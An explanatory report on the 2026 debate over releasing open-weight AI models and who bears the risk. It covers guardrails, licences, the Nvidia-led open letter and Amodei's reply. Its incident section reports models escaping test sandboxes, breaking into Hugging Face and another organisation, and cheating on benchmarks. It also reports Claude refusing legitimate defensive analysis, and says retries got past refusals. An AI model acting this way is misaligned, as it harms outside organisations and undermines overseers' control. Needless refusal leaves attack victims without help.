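# Restrictions on releasing open-weight AI models, and who bears the risk

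## What changes when a developer publishes a model's weights

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Two Chinese developers, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, publish leading models in this form, and Amazon did the same with its Ergo model on 1 December 2026. Anthropic keeps its Claude models closed, so outsiders can use them only through servers that Anthropic or its partners run. Governments, companies and researchers disagree about whether publishing a model moves the risk of misuse from the developer to the public, and about which models, if any, developers should hold back. Much of this disagreement depends on what a developer can still do about a model once strangers have copies of it.

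### Weights, fine-tuning and guardrails

A language model turns an input, such as a question, into an output through a long series of calculations. The weights are the numbers the model uses in those calculations. During training, the developer runs huge quantities of text through the model, and a program makes small adjustments to the weights until the outputs improve. The finished weights are stored as a set of files. Kimi K3, which Moonshot published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, and the newsletter Interconnected put the download at 1.56 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary external hard drive.

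Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a much smaller set of examples, to change its behaviour. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US agency that studied open weights in 2024, noted that customising a model typically takes far less skill, money and computing power than training a new one. People fine-tune models to add a language or a specialist field that the developer neglected. They can also do it to remove guardrails, the measures that stop a model from helping with harm. Users have also weakened a model's safety training by accident while tuning it for something harmless, according to research cited in *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025).

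Developers train some guardrails into a model's weights by teaching it to decline dangerous requests. They run others on their servers, as separate programs that check the traffic. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes a server-side guardrail that has a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer when a query to Fable 5 touches certain topics. A person who downloads a model's weights gets the trained-in refusals but not the server programs, and can fine-tune the refusals away.

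An open-weight release includes less than an open-source one. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which included the description of training data required by the Open Source Initiative's definition. Someone who downloads such a model can therefore alter it but cannot rebuild it from scratch.

When a developer hosts a model, it keeps the weights on its servers and users send their text there. Users who download a model can keep their text on their own machines if they have the hardware to run it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of the processors for running DeepSeek v3, a large Chinese open-weight model, at $256,000 or more. Smaller models from the same developer run on a personal computer. Analysts cited by Outlook Business expect few users to run Kimi K3 on their own machines. Users can instead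 pay for access through a cloud company that loads the weights on its servers, and the developer may never see their requests.

### The range of release options

A developer's most cautious choice is to use a model only internally. The research group Epoch AI, which tracks how developers make models available, lists Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, for example, as unreleased.

A developer can also give vetted partners access to a model. Anthropic sent a preview of its Mythos model to about 150 organisations from April 2026, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026). By November, organisations doing defensive security or biomedical work could apply for access to the current version, Mythos 5.2. Public hosted access is broader still. As long as a developer holds the weights, it can offer the same model at both levels, as Anthropic does with Mythos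 5.2 and Fable 5.2, which share one underlying model. Strong guardrails on cybersecurity and biology allow the company to offer Fable to everybody, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

Some developers go beyond hosted access and let people download a model's weights, under a licence that may be restrictive or permissive. Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi K3 is restrictive. A company that sells access to the model must first sign a separate agreement with Moonshot if its group takes in more than $20 million over twelve months. Very large products must display the name "Kimi K3". These terms protect Moonshot's income. The licence addresses misuse only with a general requirement that users obey the law. When Moonshot published Kimi K2 a year earlier, in July 2025, it added only the naming requirement to the standard MIT licence, as the programmer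 Willison (2026) recounts. The MIT licence is the usual permissive choice, and lets people do almost anything with the files if they keep the copyright notice. Z.ai used it for GLM-5.2 in June 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model*.

Developers often release a model in stages so that problems can show up before access widens. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own apps and programming interface on 23 October 2026, with the weights to follow by 4 November (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Z.ai delayed the weights of GLM-5.3 because of its cybersecurity capabilities, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, but published a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, under the MIT licence. Developers cannot recall weights once they are published, whereas they can end hosted access or drop a partner.

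### What a developer can no longer do

If somebody asks a hosted model for help breaking into a hospital's network, the developer has several chances to intervene. Its filters can catch the request, though filters also catch some harmless ones. Anthropic accepted this with Fable 5, whose filters it expected to trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions. If the request gets through, staff can find it in the logs and close the account. If a particular trick keeps working, the developer can patch the filter or the model for every user at once. As a last resort, it can withdraw the model.

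Once a developer publishes a model's weights, whoever runs a copy decides whether to screen requests. Open-weight models rarely refused hacking tasks when the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested them in July 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports occasional refusals from DeepSeek V4-Pro, mostly on reverse engineering (working out how a program functions from its compiled form). The testers got past these by retrying a few times, so they didn't need to fine-tune the model.

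Someone running a private copy of a model has no account that the developer can close. A licence can forbid certain uses, but to enforce it the developer has to learn of a breach and find a court that will act on it. Özcan and colleagues cite the case of Meta's models, which Chinese military researchers allegedly used even though the licence prohibited military use.

Patching fails for a related reason. The developer can publish a corrected version, and most honest users may well switch to it, but anyone who wants the flaw can keep the old files. Withdrawing the model is even less effective, because Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, can delete a page but not the copies people have already made. The French company Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7b model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central operator to receive takedown requests. Özcan and colleagues write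 that open-weight models come with "no undo button", and AISI likewise treats the loss of these options as permanent.

Developers have more control over hosted models than over models whose weights they have published, but the difference is easy to exaggerate. People also trick hosted models into giving forbidden answers, and NTIA pointed out that some have removed guardrails through the fine-tuning services that closed developers sell. Some downloaded models can still be controlled. The largest need data-centre hardware, so the cloud companies that host them could screen customers and cut them off, much as the developer could before release. This may not stop users who can buy the machines or quietly rent them, and it depends on each cloud company's own policy rather than the developer's.

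### What users gain

Many organisations put privacy first, and published weights let a hospital or bank run a model on its own machines without sending confidential records to an outside company. No developer can offer this privacy without also hiding criminals' requests.

Open-weight models can be cheaper to use than closed ones, but they are not always. On hacking tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. Competition among hosts can push prices down, since any of them may offer the same weights if the licence allows it. But Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, found that Moonshot charged half as much as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 5.5 and the same as OpenAI did for GPT-6.1 Sol. For a user who wants a private copy, the cost of hardware may exceed any saving.

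Users can adapt the model by retraining it on their own data, merging it with another, or compressing it to fit a small device. Mozilla gives the example of farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a phone signal, because the model is small enough to run on the phone. The ability to inspect a model matters mostly to researchers. Some safety work, including part of what AISI's Model Transparency team does, requires examining the weights, and outsiders using a hosted service see only the model's answers.

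Publishing the weights also makes users less dependent on a supplier. The company behind a hosted model can alter it without notice, raise the price or retire it. A downloaded copy stays the same for as long as its owner keeps it, which matters a lot to a firm that has built a product on it. Amazon (2026) said it published Ergo's weights because customers wanted this kind of control. For the same reason, a dangerous flaw can remain in downloaded copies after the developer tries to fix it.

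### Three meanings of responsibility

Responsibility for a risk can mean the *power to prevent* harm, *legal liability* for it, or the *burden of harm* itself, and the phrase "moves the risk to the public" does not distinguish between them when applied to publishing a model's weights. Suppose a farmer sells an old van with worn brakes, and a week later the buyer drives it down a steep street and hits a parked car. After the sale, only the buyer had the power to prevent the crash, by driving slowly or getting the brakes repaired. A court might still hold the farmer liable if the farmer knew about the brakes and kept quiet. The owner of the parked car had no part in the sale but bears the burden of harm, because the owner has a wrecked car and must pay whatever the other two do not.

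When a developer publishes a model's weights, most of the power to prevent misuse passes to the people who run copies of the model and to any company that hosts them. The developer's last good opportunity to prevent misuse is before release, which is why Moonshot, by its own account, removed material about cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data.

Publishing a model's weights does not automatically transfer legal liability to those who download them. The Kimi K3 licence states that Moonshot AI will not be liable for any damage arising from the software, but this does not settle how a court would treat a claim from a victim who never agreed to the licence.

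Victims bear the harm whether the attacker used a hosted model or a downloaded one. Publishing the weights may change how often harm occurs and how much others must spend to guard against it. AISI concluded from its tests that defenders have only a short time to prepare before the hacking abilities of today's closed models may become available without the same guardrails. The organisations that pay for those preparations have no say in the release. Someone can consistently hold that a developer can no longer prevent misuse after publishing the weights, should remain liable for it, and will in practice bear almost none of the cost.

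### Why the dispute sharpened in 2026

In July 2024 NTIA advised the US government to monitor open-weight models without restricting them. The agency assessed marginal risk, meaning the risk a release adds beyond that from existing models, tools and information, and judged the available evidence insufficient to justify limits. It also recognized that waiting for better evidence was risky, because that evidence might arrive only after a dangerous model was public.

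Chinese open-weight models have since come within months of the closed frontier. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) has the most recent measurement, from 3 December 2026. It took each open model's score on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis and looked up when a publicly available closed model first reached that score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, was 93 days behind, and Amazon Ergo, the best American one, was 177 days behind. The true lag is probably somewhat longer, since developers may reach a score privately before they release a model. The gap looks wider on hacking. Barry estimated it at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published for Epoch AI in October 2026. AISI's July tests found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

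The general lag is not much shorter than before. By Raschka's method, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind when it came out in July 2024. The bigger change is in what a model a few months behind the frontier can do. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that drew wide attention in January 2025, whereas Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 can handle many of the coding jobs that built Anthropic's business. Hacking ability has also risen. In April 2026 AISI recorded some of its largest jumps ever, from two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A lag of six or seven months would put similar jumps by open-weight models in October or November, though AISI warned that its measurements could not show whether those jumps would happen.

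## The case that open release spreads benefits and power

Supporters of open release mostly accept that developers lose control of the weights they publish, but they object more to the alternative, in which a few companies keep the best models on their own servers and everyone else rents access. Their best-known statement is an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which the chipmaker Nvidia and 24 other companies and groups published on 24 July. Moonshot had released Kimi K3 eight days earlier, and the Trump administration was considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models, as Forlini (2026) reported in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*. The letter never mentions China, but Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, read it as an attempt to prevent such restrictions.

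### The letter and its signatories

According to Willison, Microsoft organised the letter. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared it in his first post on X and later wrote that he had co-authored it. The first 25 signatories included Meta and Mistral, which had published their own models; Hugging Face, which distributes other people's models; and investors such as Andreessen Horowitz. As The Next Web pointed out in *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights*, the biggest names missing were OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the leading sellers of closed models.

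OpenAI and Google signed the letter over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*. Microsoft's copy of the letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), also lists Amazon and SpaceX. The list had more than 270 names by 3 August, and Microsoft has since closed it. Anthropic did not sign, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a reply that opposed a ban but disputed the letter's claims about safety.

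The letter first argues that open release lets startups, universities and public bodies build on an advanced model without training one from scratch or paying frontier-model prices for routine work. By August 2025 developers had shared over 38,000 modified versions of Mistral's models, 140,000 of Meta's Llama and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen, according to AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025). These counts don't show how many of the versions anybody uses. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) adds that a search-and-rescue drone running its own model doesn't have to wait for an answer from a distant server and can keep working when the connection drops.

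The signatories argue that published weights create competition among cloud companies, chipmakers and application builders as well as among model developers. An executive at Replit, a coding company that signed, told Forlini that Chinese models could put welcome pressure on prices. That pressure is limited because Kimi K3.1 Pro is no cheaper than GPT-6.1 Sol and Kimi K3's licence restricts larger hosting companies.

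The argument about customer control is stronger. Organisations want to keep their data and avoid depending on a single supplier. In June 2026, according to Forlini, the Trump administration effectively forced Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market, citing security concerns. Firms that had built products on Fable 5 had to find a replacement, a disruption that firms running downloaded models would have avoided.

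The letter's last two arguments concern safety. Outside researchers can examine a published model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards, while closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". If much of the economy runs on a few closed models, a breach or outage in any one of them affects everybody who depends on it.

The signatories concede that once released, "the weights are beyond the original developer's control", and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They still reject prohibition because, they argue, defenders need models comparable to those that attackers use, a claim Amodei disputes. But governments have other options, such as requiring tests before release, and the signatories say little about these beyond warning against "premature restrictions" and wanting protections tied to demonstrated harm.

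The signatories also defend distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. They call the technique legitimate and widely used, and want narrow rules against unlawful copying. The same week, White House official Michael Kratsios had accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 by distilling Fable 5.

### Who holds the power

The companies' letter treats concentration mainly as a problem for markets and security, but Alex Gladstein, who trains activists to use AI with the Human Rights Foundation, sees it as a problem of political freedom. In *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, Gladstein (2026) imagines a dissident who needs an AI tool to plan a protest before morning. If she types the plan into ChatGPT or Claude, the company can read it, a government can demand it from the company, and a spy or rogue employee can steal it. Large AI companies' transparency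 reports show that they comply with some government requests. Many people can't use these services at all because they have no credit card from a bank the companies trust.

A model on the dissident's own computer avoids all of this. Gladstein argues that activists can't do without AI, since the governments they oppose already use it for surveillance and censorship. The foundation has worked with dozens of activists over the past year, and Gladstein says their software includes online museums for political prisoners, apps for the families of jailed dissidents, and ways to communicate when the internet goes down. This is a participant's account, and it doesn't show how much of the work depended on open weights.

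Gladstein admits that models small enough for a phone are too weak to run the personal agents activists need. The largest models need data-centre hardware, which an activist would have to rent from a cloud company. That company could then see her plans, though she can choose one that her government has no power over. For now, the privacy argument is strongest for small and medium-sized models. Safety advocates don't want to hold back most of these, so a government could restrict the most dangerous releases and still let dissidents run models on their own laptops. That compromise will get harder as cheaper hardware lets ordinary people run more capable models.

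A broader argument for open release concerns power and doesn't depend on privacy. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute says the clearest case for open models is preventing a mass concentration of power, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Brookings warns that a small group of closed providers could capture their regulators and secure rules that keep newcomers out. AI Frontiers compares businesses that must rent AI from a few firms to peasants who must rent their ploughs. The programmer antirez objects that a few chief executives are making choices for all of humanity that nobody selected them to make.

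Publishing weights addresses part of this complaint, because anyone with a copy no longer depends on the developer's decisions. But publication spreads the ability to use a model much more widely than the ability to make one. Most of the capable open-weight models come from China, as Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, and a handful of companies there decide whether to publish the next one. AI Frontiers concedes that only a few well-funded firms may be able to afford frontier models, and that they may share them only for a time. Meta, for example, kept Muse Spark closed in April 2026 after years of publishing its Llama models, as Fortune (2026) reported. Antirez doesn't consider open release a complete remedy either, and wants a government-recognised international safety body to judge whether models are safe enough.

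Published weights are also as available to secret police as to dissidents. Supporters can fairly reply that states have the money to build or buy AI anyway, so free copies most help people with no other source. This seems right for surveillance, where states are already far ahead. It is less reassuring for attacks that a small group could carry out with little more than a capable model.

### The burden of proof

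AI Frontiers argues that the law should permit the release of open models by default, even when nobody knows whether a new model would help criminals much. In its view, regulators should restrict a powerful open model only if it poses an unacceptable risk that they can't reduce by less burdensome means, and they should weigh proven risks against the benefits that would be lost. Risk is usually described as the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, but an estimate of either can rest on good evidence or on guesswork. AI Frontiers therefore calls for a minimum level of confidence in these estimates before any restriction, just as governments need specific evidence before they restrict speech or electricity.

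In August 2025, AI Frontiers found that evidence lacking. The International AI Safety Report, a review by a large group of experts, had said that both AI's effect on the balance between hackers and defenders and its real-world effect on pandemic weapons were unclear. AI Frontiers concluded that even the best models gave bad actors "only negligible advantages". The jumps that AISI recorded in April 2026 made that judgment out of date, at least for hacking. Three months later, OpenAI's models broke into a real company during a test.

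The principle may hold without this example, but it has another problem. Evidence about a model's dangers may arrive only after release, as NTIA recognised in 2024, and AI Frontiers accepts that a developer may then be unable to withdraw the model. A government can later lift a restriction on a harmless model, but it can't recall a dangerous one it allowed to be released. This is some reason to act on weaker evidence than usual, though not as strong a reason as it first appears, because a restriction can also do lasting damage. If open developers close down or move abroad while regulators wait for better data, they won't return just because the rule is lifted.

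AI Frontiers partly addresses the problem. It proposes that governments, if necessary, require frontier developers to get an independent evaluation before release, share the findings with a public body such as AISI, and document why they chose to publish. Regulators would then have some evidence before a model is irreversibly released. AI Frontiers would also allow restrictions on technology whose only plausible use is unlawful, though hardly any general-purpose model fits that description.

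AI Frontiers also argues that vague legal duties favour closed firms even when a law treats all developers alike. If a law requires developers to use reasonable care to prevent misuse, a closed developer can show a court its filters, its logs and a list of accounts it has shut down. An open developer has none of these and can't tell what else a court would accept. Some laws exempt models that took little money or computing power to train, but once an open model exceeds the limit, its developer faces the full uncertainty. A sensible developer may therefore publish models only up to a point just below the frontier, even though no law requires it to stop there.

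The complaint about vagueness is stronger than the one about unequal treatment. Lawmakers could fix the vagueness by naming steps that an open developer can take, such as removing dangerous material from the training data. If closed developers find it easier to show that they prevent misuse, this is partly because they can prevent more of it, and a rule that aims to reduce misuse will naturally reflect that.

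### Where this side places responsibility

Someone who uses a downloaded model to rob a bank has chosen to commit a crime, and on this view that person is responsible rather than whoever published the model. Likewise, a company that builds a careless product on the model is responsible for that product. When Nvidia launched an alliance for open AI security on 27 July, it wrote that the risks of misuse "must be managed wherever advanced AI is deployed", according to Axios.

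AI Frontiers gives the fullest version of this argument, calling risk management a shared task and listing who can help stop harm. Developers can clean their data and train models to refuse. Companies that deploy a model can filter requests and watch for abuse. Banks can block suspicious payments, security firms can fix vulnerable software, and sellers of fertiliser or synthetic DNA can check their customers. A closed model's filters are therefore only one protection among several.

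Much of the power to prevent harm does move to other people once the weights are public, so it makes sense for responsibility to move with it. This works well for a hospital or a software company, which has customers, a reputation and an address, but badly for a criminal running a private copy, who won't install filters. Banks, security firms and DNA suppliers then have to provide the remaining protection at their own expense. Holding the criminal responsible also requires finding them, and the July letter concedes that modified models are hard to trace.

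Supporters of open release also argue that closed developers put outsiders at risk too. There had already been a small example when Antirez predicted that the first serious AI accident will very likely happen inside a frontier laboratory, while staff are testing a new model.

### When models under test reached outside systems

Companies test a model's hacking ability in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be cut off from everything else. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from one. They exploited a zero-day vulnerability, a flaw the software's makers didn't yet know about, and broke into Hugging Face's production systems while cheating on a benchmark. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, a day after it described a separate incident in which it had paused an unreleased model that escaped a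 sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub.

Meta disclosed a similar case on 5 August. An outside firm, Irregular, was testing Muse Spark 1.1 on a hacking exercise and had failed to block internet access. The model found a vulnerability in an unrelated organisation's systems and broke in. A letter to Meta from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) describes this incident and breaches by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models as the first publicly confirmed cases of frontier models attacking real people and companies on their own.

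These cases bear out the claim that closed developers impose risk on outsiders. Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's test and still had to deal with the break-in. The cases also lend some support to the complaint about secrecy. Outsiders couldn't find out for themselves when Meta first detected the attack, whether anyone was watching the test as it ran, or whether any Meta model had done this before, so the senator had to ask the company.

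The incidents are a weak argument for publishing weights, though, because they happened during testing, and a developer that plans to publish also has to test its model. If Meta had intended to release Muse Spark 1.1 for download, the same networking mistake would have led to the same break-in, and the public would then also have faced the risk of misuse. Better sandboxes and rules for reporting accidents would help whether or not a developer publishes its weights.

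By comparison, Kimi K3's weights were already public when the American company Frontier Security tested its defensive skills. Here too, someone had left the internet connection open. The model found it could reach GitHub, copied the benchmark's answer key and read off the solution, according to The Next Web's *China's Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026). Although it attacked nobody, Frontier Security's chief executive, Yaron Singer, was more worried by this case than by the American ones, because anyone could download Kimi K3 as it stood, while the American cases involved unreleased models or safeguards that testers had lowered on purpose. "Basically that makes this a very good hacking model," Singer told Bloomberg, in a report The Straits Times carried as *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026).

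The test doesn't support that description, because copying an answer key through an open connection takes no hacking skill. A joint evaluation by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI (2026), is more informative. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. But Singer's point about control is sound. OpenAI could pause its model after an escape, but Moonshot can't pause the copies of Kimi K3 that other people hold.

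The best evidence for open weights from that summer came after the Hugging Face break-in. The company's staff first asked Claude Opus and Fable to help analyse the attack, but both refused much of the work because their guardrails didn't distinguish between studying an attack and launching one. The staff then turned to a compressed version of Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2, which helped them work out what had happened, according to Brookings. Strict guardrails can therefore hinder the victim of an attack. A closed developer could reduce this problem by giving known defenders access with fewer limits, as Anthropic does with Mythos, but this helps only defenders who were approved before the attack.

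Antirez adds that one person with access and bad intentions could leak a closed model, which is only a few terabytes of data, before anyone has finished testing it. An open developer at least publishes after testing, and usually after similar models have been on sale for a while. The risk of leaks is a good reason to demand better security from closed laboratories. But deliberately releasing the same model carries the same danger as a leak, because both put a powerful model in strangers' hands without guardrails.

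### How far the comparison with software goes

The July letter presents open weights as the successor to open-source software, whose code anyone may read, change and share. Companies, the American military and federal agencies all use that software, and it now supports most of the internet. In the 1980s many people believed that software would advance only if companies kept tight control of their code. The signatories suggest that today's defenders of closed AI are making the same mistake.

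Open-weight models resemble open-source software fairly closely in their economics. A published model, like a published program, gives many organisations a common starting point and lets them switch suppliers. Open systems can also support profitable businesses. Brookings cites Linux and Android as examples, though it calls the analogy imperfect.

Publishing a model's weights gives much less insight than publishing a program's source code, which weakens the argument. A programmer can read source code, find the faulty line and explain the fault to others. Weights are billions or trillions of numbers, and researchers mostly have to learn what a model does by experimenting on it. Having the weights makes many more experiments possible, so the signatories are right that publication helps, but developers rarely release the training data, which further limits what researchers can learn.

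The comparison with open-source software fails most clearly on repair. When someone finds a flaw in an open-source web server, volunteers write a patch and the people running the server install it, because the flaw puts their own machines at risk. Nobody can recall the old copies, but hardly anybody wants them. When a model will help with an attack, the danger falls on other people, and the attacker has no reason to install a fix. The letter's claim that a broad community can find vulnerabilities and improve models over time is true of flaws that users want to fix, such as wrong answers or insecure code, but not of misuse.

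A closer precedent would be open-source hacking tools, which defenders use to test their own networks and criminals use to break into other people's. Their publishers can't recall them either. Yet AI Frontiers itself notes that agencies closely regulate the transfer of intrusion software under export controls. It regards these controls as targeted measures that should not extend to general-purpose technology. A frontier model is both general-purpose and increasingly good at intrusion, so the precedent doesn't settle whether similar controls should apply to it.

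### What the signatories stand to gain

Nvidia sells the chips that run AI models, so every capable free model creates more customers for it. OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to rely less on Nvidia, partly by designing their own chips, so users of open models could become more important to its business, as Forlini observes. On 3 September Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main site where people share open models, for about $12.9 billion. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Huang (2026) promised that the site would stay open to every model builder and wouldn't require Nvidia's hardware. Even so, the site would belong to a company that had warned against leaving AI in a few hands.

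Replit and Mistral, which also signed, have simpler motives. Replit pays for the models behind its product and would like them to be cheaper. Mistral publishes models, so restrictions would hurt it. OpenAI's support is harder to explain, since it mostly sells closed models and might profit from a ban on Chinese rivals. Forlini suggests that OpenAI fears a government that decides which models companies may offer, because it had to work closely with officials before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic has an interest in restrictions, because cheap open models threaten its prices.

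Signing the letter also didn't commit anyone to publishing anything, so Meta could sign it three months after keeping Muse Spark closed. In the letter, the signatories ask the government for computing power, shared training resources and restraint.

American support for open weights also depends heavily on Nvidia. Huang has become one of Washington's loudest advocates for American open-weight models, according to AsiaOne's *Huang's return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront in Washington* (2026). Gladstein writes that when Huang resigned in November, people in the industry feared this support might dwindle, and that they were relieved when Nvidia's board announced on 23 November that it would reinstate him.

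## The case that releasing a dangerous model passes its risk to the public

Safety advocates who want limits on open release agree that it has most of the benefits its supporters describe. They object that the developer decides whether to publish a dangerous model, while other people bear most of the harm if the decision turns out badly.

### Who gains and who pays

A developer that publishes a strong model usually benefits from doing so. Mike Masnick writes in Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) that this appeals to Chinese companies because, if a generation of programmers builds on Kimi or Qwen, those models become the foundation for the next generation of software, much as Linux did for the internet. Some American companies have already started building on them. According to ChinaTechNews' *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026),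 Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, gave the examples of Thinking Machines and Cursor, which both trained Kimi K2.5 further on their own data.

Misuse of an open-weight model mostly harms people who neither developed nor used it. Suppose a gang downloads a model, fine-tunes away its refusals and uses it to lock a hospital's records for ransom. The hospital, which may never have heard of the developer, had no chance to refuse the risk or charge for bearing it, and the developer can no longer revoke the gang's access.

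Before publishing a model, the developer can remove the dangerous ability or withhold the weights. After publication, hosting companies, security firms, the police and targets such as hospitals can each stop only some attacks. Safety advocates want a check before publication because that is the last point at which one party can prevent the harm.

Economists call a cost like the hospital's an *externality*, meaning an effect of a decision on people who had no part in making it. Suppose an orchard owner can earn an extra $1,000 by spraying her trees with a pesticide that will kill $5,000 worth of her neighbour's bees. Spraying leaves the two of them $4,000 worse off in total. But she keeps the $1,000 and her neighbour bears the loss, so even without malice she sprays unless a law, a lawsuit or her conscience stops her.

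Externalities can also be good. A beekeeper whose bees pollinate a neighbour's orchard earns nothing for it, so he may keep fewer hives than would be best for the two of them. Open-weight models have many such benefits. For example, a developer earns nothing when a clinic downloads its model and runs it privately. A developer that considers only its own finances will overlook much of the good a release does as well as much of the harm. Externalities alone therefore don't prove that developers publish too much, but they do make a developer's willingness to publish poor evidence that the release is good for everyone else.

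For most models, the overlooked benefits are probably larger than the overlooked harms. The harms are most likely to be larger for a model that could help a small group do enormous damage, because a clinic that wants to summarise patient notes, for example, would lose little by using a weaker model.

Closed developers can harm outsiders too, as happened when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. Stout (2026) argues in *Open Models, Closed Minds* that if governments restrict open models but tolerate weak security at closed laboratories, they protect those laboratories from the results of their failures and leave the public with the remaining risk. Stout prefers to look for the *least-cost avoider*, the party that can prevent a harm at the lowest cost. This may be the company that provides access to a model, because it can see accounts, payments and patterns of requests.

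That works when people rent a model, whether or not its weights are public. It doesn't help when someone runs a private copy, because no company can see what the user is doing. The cheapest option was for the developer to act before release, so Stout's own test supports some kind of check on the most dangerous models before anyone publishes them.

The argument also depends on one developer's restraint making a difference. If a rival publishes an equally capable model a month later, holding back has gained the public only a month. *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), an assessment by the British law firm Mishcon de Reya, accepts that withholding weights makes attacks more expensive for less skilled criminals. But it expects capable attackers to train or steal what they need, so closed weights "may buy time" without changing the long-term outcome. Extra time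 is worth having if defenders use it, but the objection is still a good reason for a rule that covers every developer instead of relying on each one to hold back voluntarily.

### Amodei's statement of 27 July

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed such a rule three days after Nvidia and other companies published their open letter. Critics had accused Anthropic of wanting a ban on open-weight models to protect its business. Amodei wrote on Anthropic's website that the company had never advocated one.

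He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", because they cost nothing beyond the computing power to run them and are useful to businesses, developers and researchers. In economics, a public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that nobody can stop anyone from using. Published weights fit this definition well, which is worrying when a model is dangerous, because nobody can stop a terrorist from using it.

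Amodei then ranked two threats. He most fears that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, will build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. He considers it irrelevant whether such a government publishes its models, because the most dangerous one might be trained in secret and given only to the Chinese army and security services.

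His second fear is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will have serious alignment problems, meaning they pursue aims their developers didn't intend. Here he thinks open weights may increase the risk, because developers lose control of them. But he argues that banning American businesses from using them would not reduce it, since "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

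Amodei proposed three measures:

- The United States should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and should crack down on smuggling. He expects this mainly to keep the Chinese government from overtaking the United States. It would also make it harder to train dangerous models beyond the reach of American law.
- Governments should deter industrial-scale distillation. He argues that copying from American models lets Chinese developers build much better models than their chips would otherwise allow, and can bring them within a few months of the frontier.
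- All sufficiently capable models, open and closed, should undergo mandatory safety tests before release, covering cyberattacks, biological weapons and alignment. He welcomed industry proposals that would exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities.

Only the testing proposal deals directly with the risk that a release passes to the public. Chip controls and action against distillation would slow Chinese developers whether or not they publish anything, so someone can accept the case for testing and reject the other two proposals. Amodei admits that testing would have to be global to work, so China's government would have to take part. He thinks this may be possible for biological weapons, because China has its own reasons to fear them.

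He agreed with the companies' letter that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition, at least for some uses. He disputed its claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he worried that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials. Developing and distributing a defence would take years even in the best case, as it did with Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for Covid-19 vaccines.

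Amodei wants to settle such disagreements by testing models before release, but tests can resolve only part of them. Testing can show whether a model gives useful instructions for making a virus, but not how quickly governments would produce a vaccine or how many hospitals would install a security update in time. Somebody would still have to judge whether the danger is acceptable.

The July statement also doesn't say what should happen to a model that fails. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, had already proposed that governments have the power to stop or discourage a release when there is a serious risk of catastrophe. Amodei made the same proposal in an essay that month and wanted third parties to do the testing, according to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic CEO says government should be able to block new models*. A summary by Fudan University adds that he based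 the proposal on aviation safety and would test models above a computing-power threshold. So although Amodei opposes a ban on open weights as a category, he would let a government stop the release of a particular open-weight model.

### Equal duties for open and closed models

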